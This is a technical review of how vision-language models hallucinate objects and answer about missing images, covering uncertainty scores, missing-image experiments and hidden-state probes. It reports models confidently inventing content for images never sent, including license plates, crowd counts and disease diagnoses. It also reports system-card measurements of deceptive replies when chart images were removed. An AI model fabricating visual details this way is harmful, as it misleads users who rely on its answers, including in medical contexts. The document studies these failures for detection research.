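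The drop is similar for an open-ended question. When Lan and colleagues asked for a list of the most likely objects in the image, the probability that the answer would begin with the object's name fell by 79% after the replacement, and the name's median rank among all possible first tokens fell from 85th to 458th. They interpret the low ranks as a sign that the model encodes even visible objects weakly, which seems doubtful. Only one word can come first, and it might be "The" or another object in the photo, so the size of the fall is more informative than either rank.

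In free captions, the models mentioned less when most of the photo was hidden. With three quarters of each photo blacked out, Qwen3-VL-8B's captions covered 36.9% of the annotated content, down from 47.6%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 6.8% to 9.8%. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed in about the same way. So a model that doesn't choose "unknown" may still leave things out of a caption when it isn't asked about them.

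### Whether invented words are less certain

If evidence for an object is usually weaker when it isn't there, then the model should be less confident when it names an invented object. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a score for each object word in a caption:

u(object) = −log p(object | image, preceding text)

A word with probability 0.9 gets a score of 0.11, and a word with probability 0.1 gets 2.3. Invented objects mostly had high scores, and real ones mostly had low scores. To correct captions, Zhou and colleagues replaced high-scoring nouns with a placeholder for "I don't know" and trained a second model to rewrite the result.

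*First Logit Boosting* (2026) found the same tendency with entropy, which takes in the whole vocabulary instead of only the chosen word:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more words. Average entropy was higher at invented nouns than at correct ones.

Output probabilities can differ on average between real and invented objects and still be mediocre at telling them apart. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of distinguishing real object words from invented ones in captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote for 1,000 MSCOCO photos. The measures based on output probabilities, including entropy, had AUROCs of at most about 0.75. A score based on how widely the model's attention spread over different kinds of region did slightly better, at 0.766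 and 0.757 for the two models.

One reason is that these measures respond to any uncertainty about the next word, and much of that uncertainty has nothing to do with the image. Suppose a photo clearly shows a sofa, and the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.50 and "couch" 0.45. The score for "sofa" is 0.69, although the two words for the object have a combined probability of 0.95. Now suppose the caption of a kitchen photo has reached "pots and". The model gives "pans" a probability of 0.97 because it usually comes next, so its score is only 0.03, even if the photo has no pans in it. This score would wrongly rank the sofa as more likely to be a hallucination than the pans.

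*First Logit Boosting* found that the model's next-word predictions are more certain after "The" than after other openings. This could be because "the" often refers back to something the caption has already mentioned, which leaves fewer nouns to choose from.

### Asking several times

Semantic entropy, a measure that researchers developed for text models, avoids the sofa problem by grouping answers according to their meaning. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, adapted it to images. Their method makes five versions of the input, each with a slightly stronger blur on the photo and a rewording of the question by a small language model. The VLM answers all five. The small model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the groups:

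U = −Σ p(group) log p(group)

Here p(group) is the share of answers in the group. Suppose someone asks what is on the stove. If all five answers are "a kettle", U is 0. If two are "a kettle", two are "a pot" and one is "nothing", U is 1.52 with logarithms to base 2. Zhang and colleagues label an answer as a hallucination when U is above 1, so they would flag only the second case.

With that threshold, the method can never flag a false yes. Five yes-or-no answers disagree most when they split three to two, which gives a U of 0.97 (0.67 with natural logarithms). A user would need a lower threshold for questions about whether an object is present.

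On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions about images, the method correctly sorted 82.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers into hallucinated and sound, compared with 72.5% for ordinary semantic entropy. Changing only the photo gave 77.1%, and changing only the wording gave 74.3%. Disagreement between the five answers can therefore come from either source, and the final score doesn't distinguish between them. Accuracy also depended on the small model that rewrote the questions and compared the answers. Using smaller or larger versions of that model lowered accuracy to between 50.9% and 73.4%.

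Zhang and colleagues assume that blurring a photo leaves its meaning unchanged, which may be wrong for questions about small objects. If a model's answer about a tiny kettle changes after the blur, the blur may have erased the kettle, and the model's earlier confidence could have been justified.

### Measuring what the image contributes

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, measure something closer to grounding, namely how much less certain the model becomes when it loses the important part of the image. Their method has four steps:

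1. Record the average entropy of the words in the model's answer, H(full).
2. Use the model's attention in its middle and later layers to find the patches it attended to most while answering.
3. Hide those patches and compute the entropy of the same answer again, H(masked).
4. Combine the two, where a higher score means a greater risk of error:

score = H(full) − α [H(masked) − H(full)]

The part in brackets is the image's contribution, and α sets how much it counts.

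In another invented example, a model answers "a kettle" for two photos of stoves, with H(full) at 0.3 both times. The first stove has a kettle on it, and hiding the attended patches raises the entropy to 1.2. The second has only a saucepan. The model bases that answer on the look of the kitchen, so hiding the patches raises the entropy only to 0.4. The contributions are 0.9 and 0.1. With α at 0.6, the scores are −0.24 and 0.24. H(full) is the same for both answers, but the combined score ranks the wrong one as riskier.

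Park and colleagues tested the method on ViLP, which pairs each question with one image that matches common knowledge and others that contradict it. GPT-5 judged which answers were correct. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the combined score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.637 for semantic entropy, 0.556 for VL-Uncertainty, and 0.563 for the model's own confidence rating from 0 to 100. Across four models and four datasets, the combined score's AUROC ranged from 0.641 to 0.886 and was usually the highest. An exception was InternVL3.5-8B on ViLP, where VL-Uncertainty reached 0.674 and the combined score 0.652.

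None of these datasets focuses on missing objects, and the method might work less well for them. When a model correctly answers that there is no kettle, no single region of the image holds the evidence. If part of the counter is hidden, the photo still shows no kettle, so the entropy may barely change, and a correct "no" may look as poorly grounded as a guess.

### Confident hallucinations

ViLP also shows when ordinary uncertainty fails. Park and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for images that fit expectations and images that contradict them:

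| Measure | Model | Image fits | Image contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.832 | 0.484 |
| Entropy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Image's contribution | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.609 | 0.752 |
| Image's contribution | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| Both combined | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| Both combined | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.681 | 0.601 |

When the image contradicted expectations, LLaVA's entropy was no better than chance at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Qwen's was slightly worse than chance, so its wrong answers tended to be more confident than its right ones. A model that follows the language prior can give a high-confidence answer that the image contradicts. Questions about absent objects that fit the scene carry the same risk, so an entropy-based detector would probably miss many of the false yeses that matter most. The image's contribution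 separated wrong answers from right ones better on images that contradicted expectations, and worse on images that matched them.

A model can give a confident false "yes" and still have an internal signal that the object is absent. Suppose, as a simplification, that Δ, the model's preference for "yes", is the sum of what the photo supports and what the scene leads the model to expect. In one model, the photo counts against a kettle (−2) but the expectation is very strong (+5). In another, the photo contributes nothing (0) and the expectation is +3. Both have a Δ of 3, so they say "yes" with a probability of 95% and have the same entropy, but only the first has an absence signal. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the hidden states, for instance by using probes to compare cases in which the model is equally confident.

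High uncertainty is just as ambiguous, since it may be about whether a shiny shape is a kettle or only about how to word the answer. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) tries to isolate uncertainty about the image. It applies the logit lens to the final-layer states of the visual tokens and averages the entropy over all of them, which helps find cases where the image is ambiguous but the sampled answers agree. However, if the model processes the image before the question, this average can't show uncertainty about the kettle specifically.

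A model's confidence also depends on when it is measured. *MissingBench-Verified* had Qwen3-VL-8B answer immediately, without writing a justification, and recorded its probabilities. The model gave "not visible" an average probability of 0.42 for edited photos and 0.09 for originals. This probability separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.82, so some of the information that distinguished them was available before the model wrote anything. In a subset of 179 edited photos, the model correctly answered "not visible" for 37.4% when it answered immediately and for 27.9% when it wrote a justification first.

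## Experiments that take the image away

When an experiment replaces one object in a photo, the rest of the scene can still suggest the missing object, as a kitchen can suggest a kettle. Removing the whole image avoids that problem. Any visual detail in the answer must then come from the question or the model's training, and a good answer to most questions is that there is no image.

Researchers remove the image in two ways. Some send only the question, so a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B receives no visual tokens. Others send a black picture, which the model still converts into 576 visual tokens, so only the content of those tokens changes.

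### Questions about images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without an image. The questions cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to crowds and circuit diagrams. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage.

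The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. With no image to look at, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The measured mirage rate may be slightly too high, because a confident general answer that describes no image would also be counted as a mirage.

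A model's mirage rate depended heavily on how strongly the text implied that an image existed. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps acknowledged the missing image more often than the same models did through the developer interface, but that difference disappeared when the message mentioned an attachment. Even a false mention of an attachment is evidence that there is an image, so a model could have a signal that no image arrived and still give more weight to the text.

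The invented images were also atypical in how often they showed disease. In 200 runs for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini 3 Pro was told that one image was attached, and it diagnosed disease more often than it called the image normal or declined. Common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanomas.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the images, and compared the results with normal scores:

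mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The table below uses the published counts for three benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy without images, then with them.

| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% |
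| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's mirage scores here are only 47 to 55%. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. Guessing also accounts for some of each score, because the questions have four or five options. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that normally scores 70% would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random.

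Much of the remaining accuracy comes from the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues showed this by training a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. High accuracy without images therefore depends as much on the benchmark as on the model.

GPT-5.1's scores with and without a notice that the image was missing are more relevant to whether a model registers its absence. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image had been removed and was asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that it operates differently when it proceeds as if an image were there. If so, receiving no image affected GPT-5.1 differently from being told that there was none. But the added text also asked for a guess and for reasons, which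 alone may have changed the answers, and the experiment did not measure internal states.

### Missing images in the laboratories' own tests

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often a model's reply was deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. During training, OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when something needed for a task, such as an image, was missing. The rate may therefore have fallen because GPT-5 is more willing to mention a missing image, rather than because it is better at detecting one.

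The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two later models, this time counting any attempt to answer:

| CharXiv without images | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI found that part of the increase came from prompts with instructions like "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of declining to answer. A model that follows that instruction can't report that the chart is missing, so a made-up integer is poor evidence that it failed to register the chart's absence. The output format doesn't explain the whole increase, since GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the format requirements were lenient.

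Later tests include missing images as one case in a broader category. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), researchers regenerated the last reply in real user conversations and labeled the new replies for several kinds of deception. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. These tests are closer to everyday use, but they score only replies. When a model answers without an image, they can't show whether it lacks an internal signal that the image is missing or has one that doesn't determine its reply.

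### A black picture in three stages

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tried to separate those possibilities in nine open models. They used 1,000 questions with photos, of which 350 came from POPE, 250 were about spatial relations, 250 needed outside knowledge and 150 were about counting. Each model answered every question with the original photo and with a black image of the same size, giving 9,000 model-question pairs.

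Their measure of whether the black picture registers is called Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD). It uses six fixed sentences, such as "The image is completely black" and "I cannot determine the answer from this image". For each sentence a, the researchers compute the average log probability of its tokens:

S(a | image) = (1/|a|) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, image, question)

LAD = max over a of [S(a | black) − S(a | photo)]

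Suppose the average log-probability per token of "The image is completely black" is −5 with a kitchen photo and −2 with the black picture. If no other sentence gains more, LAD is 3, so each token became about 20 times more probable on average. Hong and Quan count the picture as registered if LAD is above 1.5, which means tokens became about 4.5 times more probable, even if the model doesn't write the sentence.

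The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) then measures how far the model's predictions depend on the photo. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with the photo and with the black picture:

VNS = Σ p(w | photo) log [p(w | photo) / p(w | black)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the final score averages the 30% of positions in the answer where the divergence is largest. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the photo and 0.5 with the black picture, and gives "no" the remaining probability, the divergence is 0.37. If "yes" instead falls to 0.1 with the black picture, the divergence is 1.76. The threshold is 1, so an answer can count as not depending on the image even if removing the image lowers the probability of "yes" from near-certainty to 0.5.

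For pairs that pass both thresholds, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, classifies the reply to the black picture as answering or declining to answer.

| Category | LAD above 1.5 | VNS above 1 | Reply to black picture | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | no | not considered | not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | yes | no | not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | yes | yes | answers | 28.1% |
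| Robust refusal | yes | yes | declines or reports a black image | 47.8% |

"Sycophancy" is a loose label here, because no user pressured the models. The 28.1% covers only some of the invented answers. Models answered the black picture in about 47% of all pairs, and the rest of those answers were classed as perceptual blindness or language shortcut.

The differences between models are much larger than the averages suggest:

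| Model | Perceptual blindness | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.0% | 29.7% | 4.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.6% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
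| Pixtral-12B | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% |

Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%, a figure that Hong and Quan have withdrawn. Instead of reading the replies, those versions compared the likelihood of the model's own reply with that of a fixed refusal sentence:

CS = S(model's reply | black) − S(refusal sentence | black)

The old rule treated any CS above 0 as a sign that a made-up answer was more probable than a refusal. But a model builds its reply from its most probable tokens, so the reply is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the reply is itself a refusal. CS was above 0 for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs it applied to, and 4,299 of those replies were refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer for only 1.1% of the black pictures, yet the old rule classified 98.9% of its pairs as visual sycophancy.

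Some of the remaining answers are true, such as "No" to "Is there a kettle in the image?" when the picture is black, but the judge can still count them as answers. This doesn't explain the overall result, because visual sycophancy was about as common for spatial questions (25.1%) and questions needing outside knowledge (29.3%), which usually presuppose objects that a black picture doesn't show. The exact share depends on the thresholds, and raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2 lowers visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%.

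### What registering a black picture amounts to

The interpretation depends more on the choice of sentences than on the thresholds. Hong and Quan repeated the analysis for three models with one sentence at a time. "The image is completely black" reproduced nearly all the original labels. "I cannot determine the answer from this image" and similar statements reproduced only 4 to 29%, because their probability hardly changed when the picture turned black. LAD therefore mostly measures whether a model gives "black" a higher probability as a description of a black picture than of a photo. This shows that the image affects the output, but not that the model judges something needed for the answer to be missing. A model could still express that judgement in other words. Qwen3-VL-8B refused in 93% of pairs, even though the probability of "I cannot determine the answer" also barely rose for most of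 its questions.

Hong and Quan also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the model had received a photo or a black picture, using the hidden state at the last text token. The best probe for each of the nine models had an accuracy of at least 0.99. For eight of the models, accuracy was above 0.99 from the first layer on.

By itself, this is weak evidence of an absence signal, because a black picture differs from a natural photo in almost every respect, including brightness, contrast and the variety of its patches. Almost any of these differences could reach the text positions, so the probe could succeed by detecting darkness, for example, even if no state represents a missing image. The probe's accuracy also doesn't help explain the replies, since it was near perfect both for Qwen3-VL-32B, which gave an answer for 1.1% of the black pictures, and for Molmo2-4B, which did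 so for 99.4%. The term "perceptual blindness" fits Molmo2 poorly, because its hidden states clearly distinguish the pictures that it supposedly can't tell apart.

The experiment included two controls. A probe trained on randomly assigned labels stayed near 50% accuracy, so the method doesn't find a difference between arbitrary groups. A probe also separated photos from random noise with at least 99% accuracy, so darkness isn't the only cue that works. But noise is just as unlike a photo as a black picture is. A more informative experiment would train the probe on black pictures and test it on noise, or include photos taken at night. A probe for a missing object needs a stricter check, such as repeating the test with the visual input removed.

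Llama-3.2-11B was the exception in the earliest layers, where accuracy was 0.19. Its text positions can't receive anything from the image before the first cross-attention layer, so their hidden states should be the same with either picture. Accuracy probably fell below 0.5 because the probe's training data often included the same question with the opposite label. By layer 4 accuracy was 1.00, which shows how quickly a large difference between images reaches the text.

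Hong and Quan conclude from the probe that the hidden states encode that the image is missing, and that a failure to detect the blank input therefore doesn't explain the made-up answers. They don't claim that the models use this signal. "Missing" may be too strong, because the experiment shows only that the hidden states differ between photos and blank pictures.

### Larger models, human readers and training

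Hong and Quan report that visual sycophancy increases with size within a generation of models. From Llama-3.2-11B to the 90-billion-parameter version, it rose from 34.3 to 48.0%, while refusals fell from 44.5 to 16.9%. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 72B, it rose from 25.5 to 40.1%. The Llama result is more convincing because the total share of black pictures that the model answered also rose, from 45.8 to 76.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL, that total fell slightly, from 45.8 to 40.4%, so the larger model mostly moved from one kind of invented answer to another. When the pictures were noise instead of black, Qwen2.5-VL's visual sycophancy fell with size, from 46.2 to 6.9%. Both large models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected their answers.

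The change between generations is clearer. Qwen3-VL refused far more often than Qwen2.5-VL at both sizes, on both black pictures and noise. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training caused this, but other things also changed between the generations.

Two people outside the research checked the categories by comparing replies to the photo and to the black picture for 150 pairs, without seeing any scores. LAD distinguished replies that acknowledged a problem with the image from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.885. VNS distinguished changed or missing answers from unchanged ones, with an AUROC of 0.749. Some of the agreement with LAD is automatic, because a model that writes "The image is black" must have given similar sentences a high probability.

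The readers agreed on 25 replies in the visual sycophancy group, and 20 of those gave a direct answer with no sign that the picture was black. A user reading such a reply couldn't tell that the black picture had affected the model's probabilities. The 80% share is less meaningful than the examples, since the category excludes refusals by definition. Under the withdrawn rule, the same 20 replies made up 44% of the group.

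The researchers then tried to fix the problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely and a rejected one less likely. One run preferred replies to the real photo and rejected replies to the black picture. Accuracy on real photos barely changed, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the model answered the question for 99.7% of the black pictures, up from 45.8%. Another run preferred successful step-by-step reasoning over hallucinated answers. Accuracy fell to 61.4%, mainly because the model became too cautious on POPE questions, where its accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 46.3%.

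Hong and Quan conclude that this kind of training changes which reply the model gives without changing how it uses the image. But the first run's failure has a simpler explanation. They chose its 3,087 training pairs with the old rule, which counted refusals as visual sycophancy. If the training questions resembled the test questions, about 65% of the rejected replies were refusals, so the run mostly trained the model not to refuse. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether better-chosen examples would work.

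### Mirages when there is an image

A model could also ignore an image that it did receive and answer as it would have without one. This is hard to study because the reply looks the same either way. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, label such replies indirectly. They run the model twice on each question, with and without the image:

- The reply is mirage-like if both runs give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
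- It is not mirage-like if the run without the image expresses uncertainty or says that the question needs an image.
- It is ambiguous, and the researchers leave it out, if the model answers without the image but gives a different answer or description with it.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four rewordings of each question so that the question's topic wouldn't reveal the label. When one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another didn't, the two replies formed a matched pair about the same image. They then trained probes on hidden states from the run with the image, mostly in two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on matched pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The text classifier uses only the words of the reply.

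| Model | Benchmark | Linear probe | Text classifier | Probe on difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

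The linear probes do better than the text classifier, so they seem to pick up something beyond the wording of the replies, but the margin is often small. The data are also limited, with only 18 matched examples for Ovis2.5-2B on MedXpertQA.

The last column is the least informative, despite its much higher accuracy. Its probes read the difference between the hidden states with the image and those without it, and the run without the image also helps determine the label. If the model writes in that run that it can't see an image, the reply counts as not mirage-like, and the run's hidden states probably reveal the refusal. The high accuracy may therefore show only that a probe can recognize a refusal.

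A more basic problem is that the label records whether the model would have answered without the image, not whether it used the image when it had one. Suppose a user asks what color the fire engine is, and the model answers "red" both with and without the image. The label is mirage-like even if the model used the image when it was available. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a behavioral proxy and their evidence correlational.

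They suggest that mirages come from two mechanisms. With textual biases, the model works out an answer from the question and ignores visual information. With spurious images, it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes work best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like replies needed the image. For MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA the figures were 58 and 50%, so mirages there might mix both mechanisms and be harder for one probe to separate. They also measured how much the question alone helps a model find the correct answer a*:

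PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

Ovis2.5-2B's average Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The negative score means that, on average, the VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely.

These results fit the proposal but don't test it directly. VQA-RAD differs from the other benchmarks in many ways, including its short questions and answers. When the researchers trained separate probes for questions that did and didn't seem to need an image, accuracy stayed around 60%, although separating the mechanisms should have raised it. They suggest that humans and models may need images for different questions. A stronger test for spurious images would be to decode the invented content. If a model is about to describe a kidney slide that nobody sent, a probe trained on real slides should find kidney features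 before the model writes "kidney", and changing those features should change the description.

### Fading dependence on the image in captions

A model may use the image less as its caption gets longer. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) analyzed human labels for 16,000 InstructBLIP captions and found that inaccurate descriptions were more common towards the end. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding about invented objects.

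They then looked at how much each word depended on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a caption for a photo, and the researchers had it process the same caption again without the photo. At each word they compared the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

A scaled JSD of 0 means that removing the photo didn't change the probabilities, and 1 means that the probabilities with and without the photo don't overlap. Many words had low values. The opening words of a sentence depended more on the photo, and the words after them followed largely from the text. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a single photo, so it is weak evidence about captions in general.

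Hong and Quan found something similar in much shorter answers from seven models. The answers averaged 37 tokens, and replacing the photo with a black picture had its largest effect at about the 11th token on average. The largest effect came at almost the same position when they used noise or an unrelated photo instead.

Divergence can be low even when the model is still using the image. Once a caption says "a kettle on the", the word "stove" is likely with or without the photo, partly because "kettle" already carries information from the photo. The language prior can also cause errors this way, for example by adding a kettle that isn't in the photo once the caption has mentioned a kitchen.

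Follow-up questions suggest that some of these errors don't come from failing to see the image. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 captions, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the photo. It answered "no" about 10% of the time. Object detectors gave those objects lower scores, so the later "no" was more often right than the caption. In those cases, the model could find evidence against the object in the photo when a question named it. The result doesn't show that this evidence was active while the model wrote the caption.

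### A missing image and a missing kettle

A signal that an image is missing doesn't need to depend on the question, whereas a signal that a kettle is missing from an image does. A model could therefore be very good at detecting blank pictures and still answer "yes" when asked whether a picture without a kettle contains one.

Hong and Quan replaced some photos with unrelated ones that contained none of the objects in the question, and recorded how often a model asserted that those objects were there. They also ran 200 standard adversarial POPE questions per model. The last column below gives the rate of false "yes" answers, calculated from their accuracy figures and shares of "yes" answers, assuming half the objects were absent.

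| Model | Answered a black picture | Asserted objects missing from an unrelated photo | False yeses on adversarial POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 12.2% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 37.8% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.7% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 15.1% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 37.8% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 32.1% | 10% |
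| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 54.2% | 47% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 37.1% | 40% |

Qwen3-VL-32B almost always declined to answer questions about a black picture, but it said that a fifth of the absent objects were present. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about nearly half the black pictures but affirmed only 2% of the absent objects. The difference in false yeses is partly due to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stronger bias towards "no", since it also denied 26% of the objects that were present. But it was also better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, with a d′ of about 2.7 against 1.8 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Pixtral-12B and Molmo2-4B did badly on both tests. Across the nine models, the rate of answering about black pictures and the rate of false yeses had a correlation of about 0.5, which could be due to chance with so few models.

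The two abilities also seem largely separate on individual questions. LAD predicted whether the model's answer about the original photo was right with an AUROC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing. A strong response to a blank picture therefore doesn't show that a model registers one missing object in a picture it can see.

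## Probes trained on hidden states

A probe can distinguish a black image from a photo using almost any cue. But photos of a kitchen with and without a kettle look much alike, so a probe that distinguishes them must be using either information about the kettle or some other cue that tends to accompany its absence. Probes are difficult to interpret mostly because it is hard to tell which of these they are using.

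### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether LLaVA-1.5-7B holds evidence about a kettle when it answers the question. She asks "Is there a kettle in the image?" about several thousand photos, half of them with a kettle, and saves the hidden state at one position after one layer. This is a vector h of 4,096 numbers, which a linear probe turns into a probability:

p(absent) = σ(w · h + b)

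The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is high for photos without a kettle and low for photos with one, while the VLM stays frozen. Some probes replace the single weighted sum with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns.

The position a probe reads limits what it can find. In a model that processes the image first, the state at an image position contains nothing about the question, while the state at the end of the prompt can combine information from both. For captions, *TruthPrInt* (2025) reads the state one token before the object's name, which gives a warning before the model writes the name. Other probes read the state at the name itself.

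The researcher then tests the probe on examples left out of training. If she divides the examples at random, questions about the same photo can land in both the training and test sets, and the probe may score well partly by recognizing photos. Keeping all questions about a photo in the same set prevents this. Testing on other kinds of objects or on another dataset is stricter still.

### Absent objects, invented words and coming errors

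Some published probes predict whether an object is absent from the picture, some whether a word in a caption names an invented object, and some whether the model is about to give a wrong answer. Only the first kind is trained on labels that are directly about absence.

If a model is asked whether two photos without a kettle contain one, and it says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, an absence probe should give the same output for both, while an error probe should flag only the false "yes". The error probe should also flag a false "no" about a clearly visible mug, even though nothing is missing. An error probe would work well by detecting general uncertainty, even if that uncertainty had nothing to do with absence.

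Labels that mark which objects named in a caption are invented are more useful here. The model affirms every object it names in a caption, so the probe compares real and invented objects that the model has affirmed. But invented objects tend to appear later in a caption, and some nouns are invented more often than others.

The labels usually come from CHAIR's word matching, which makes systematic mistakes. CHAIR counted 440 hallucinations in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, and *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) attributes 127 of them to CHAIR's own errors. For example, CHAIR counted the color orange as a fruit, "seated" as a seat, and "no dog" as a dog. A probe trained on labels like the "no dog" one would learn to flag the model for correctly reporting an absence.

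### Predicting an error before the first word

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of error probes, covering eight models. It uses 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, about two thirds of them yes/no. GPT-4 labeled hallucinations by comparing each model's answers with the reference answers, and its labels matched the human consensus 97% of the time in a check of 200 examples. Small neural networks then learned to predict the labels from states that each model computes before it writes anything.

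The table shows the AUROC of these probes. The encoder column uses the average of the image encoder's outputs. The other columns use the language model's state at the last image position or at the end of the prompt.

| Model | Encoder | Last image position, final layer | End of prompt, first layer | End of prompt, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.717 | 0.935 |
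| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.768 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.861 | 0.915 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.863 | 0.903 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.500 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.504 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.862 | 0.896 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.614 |

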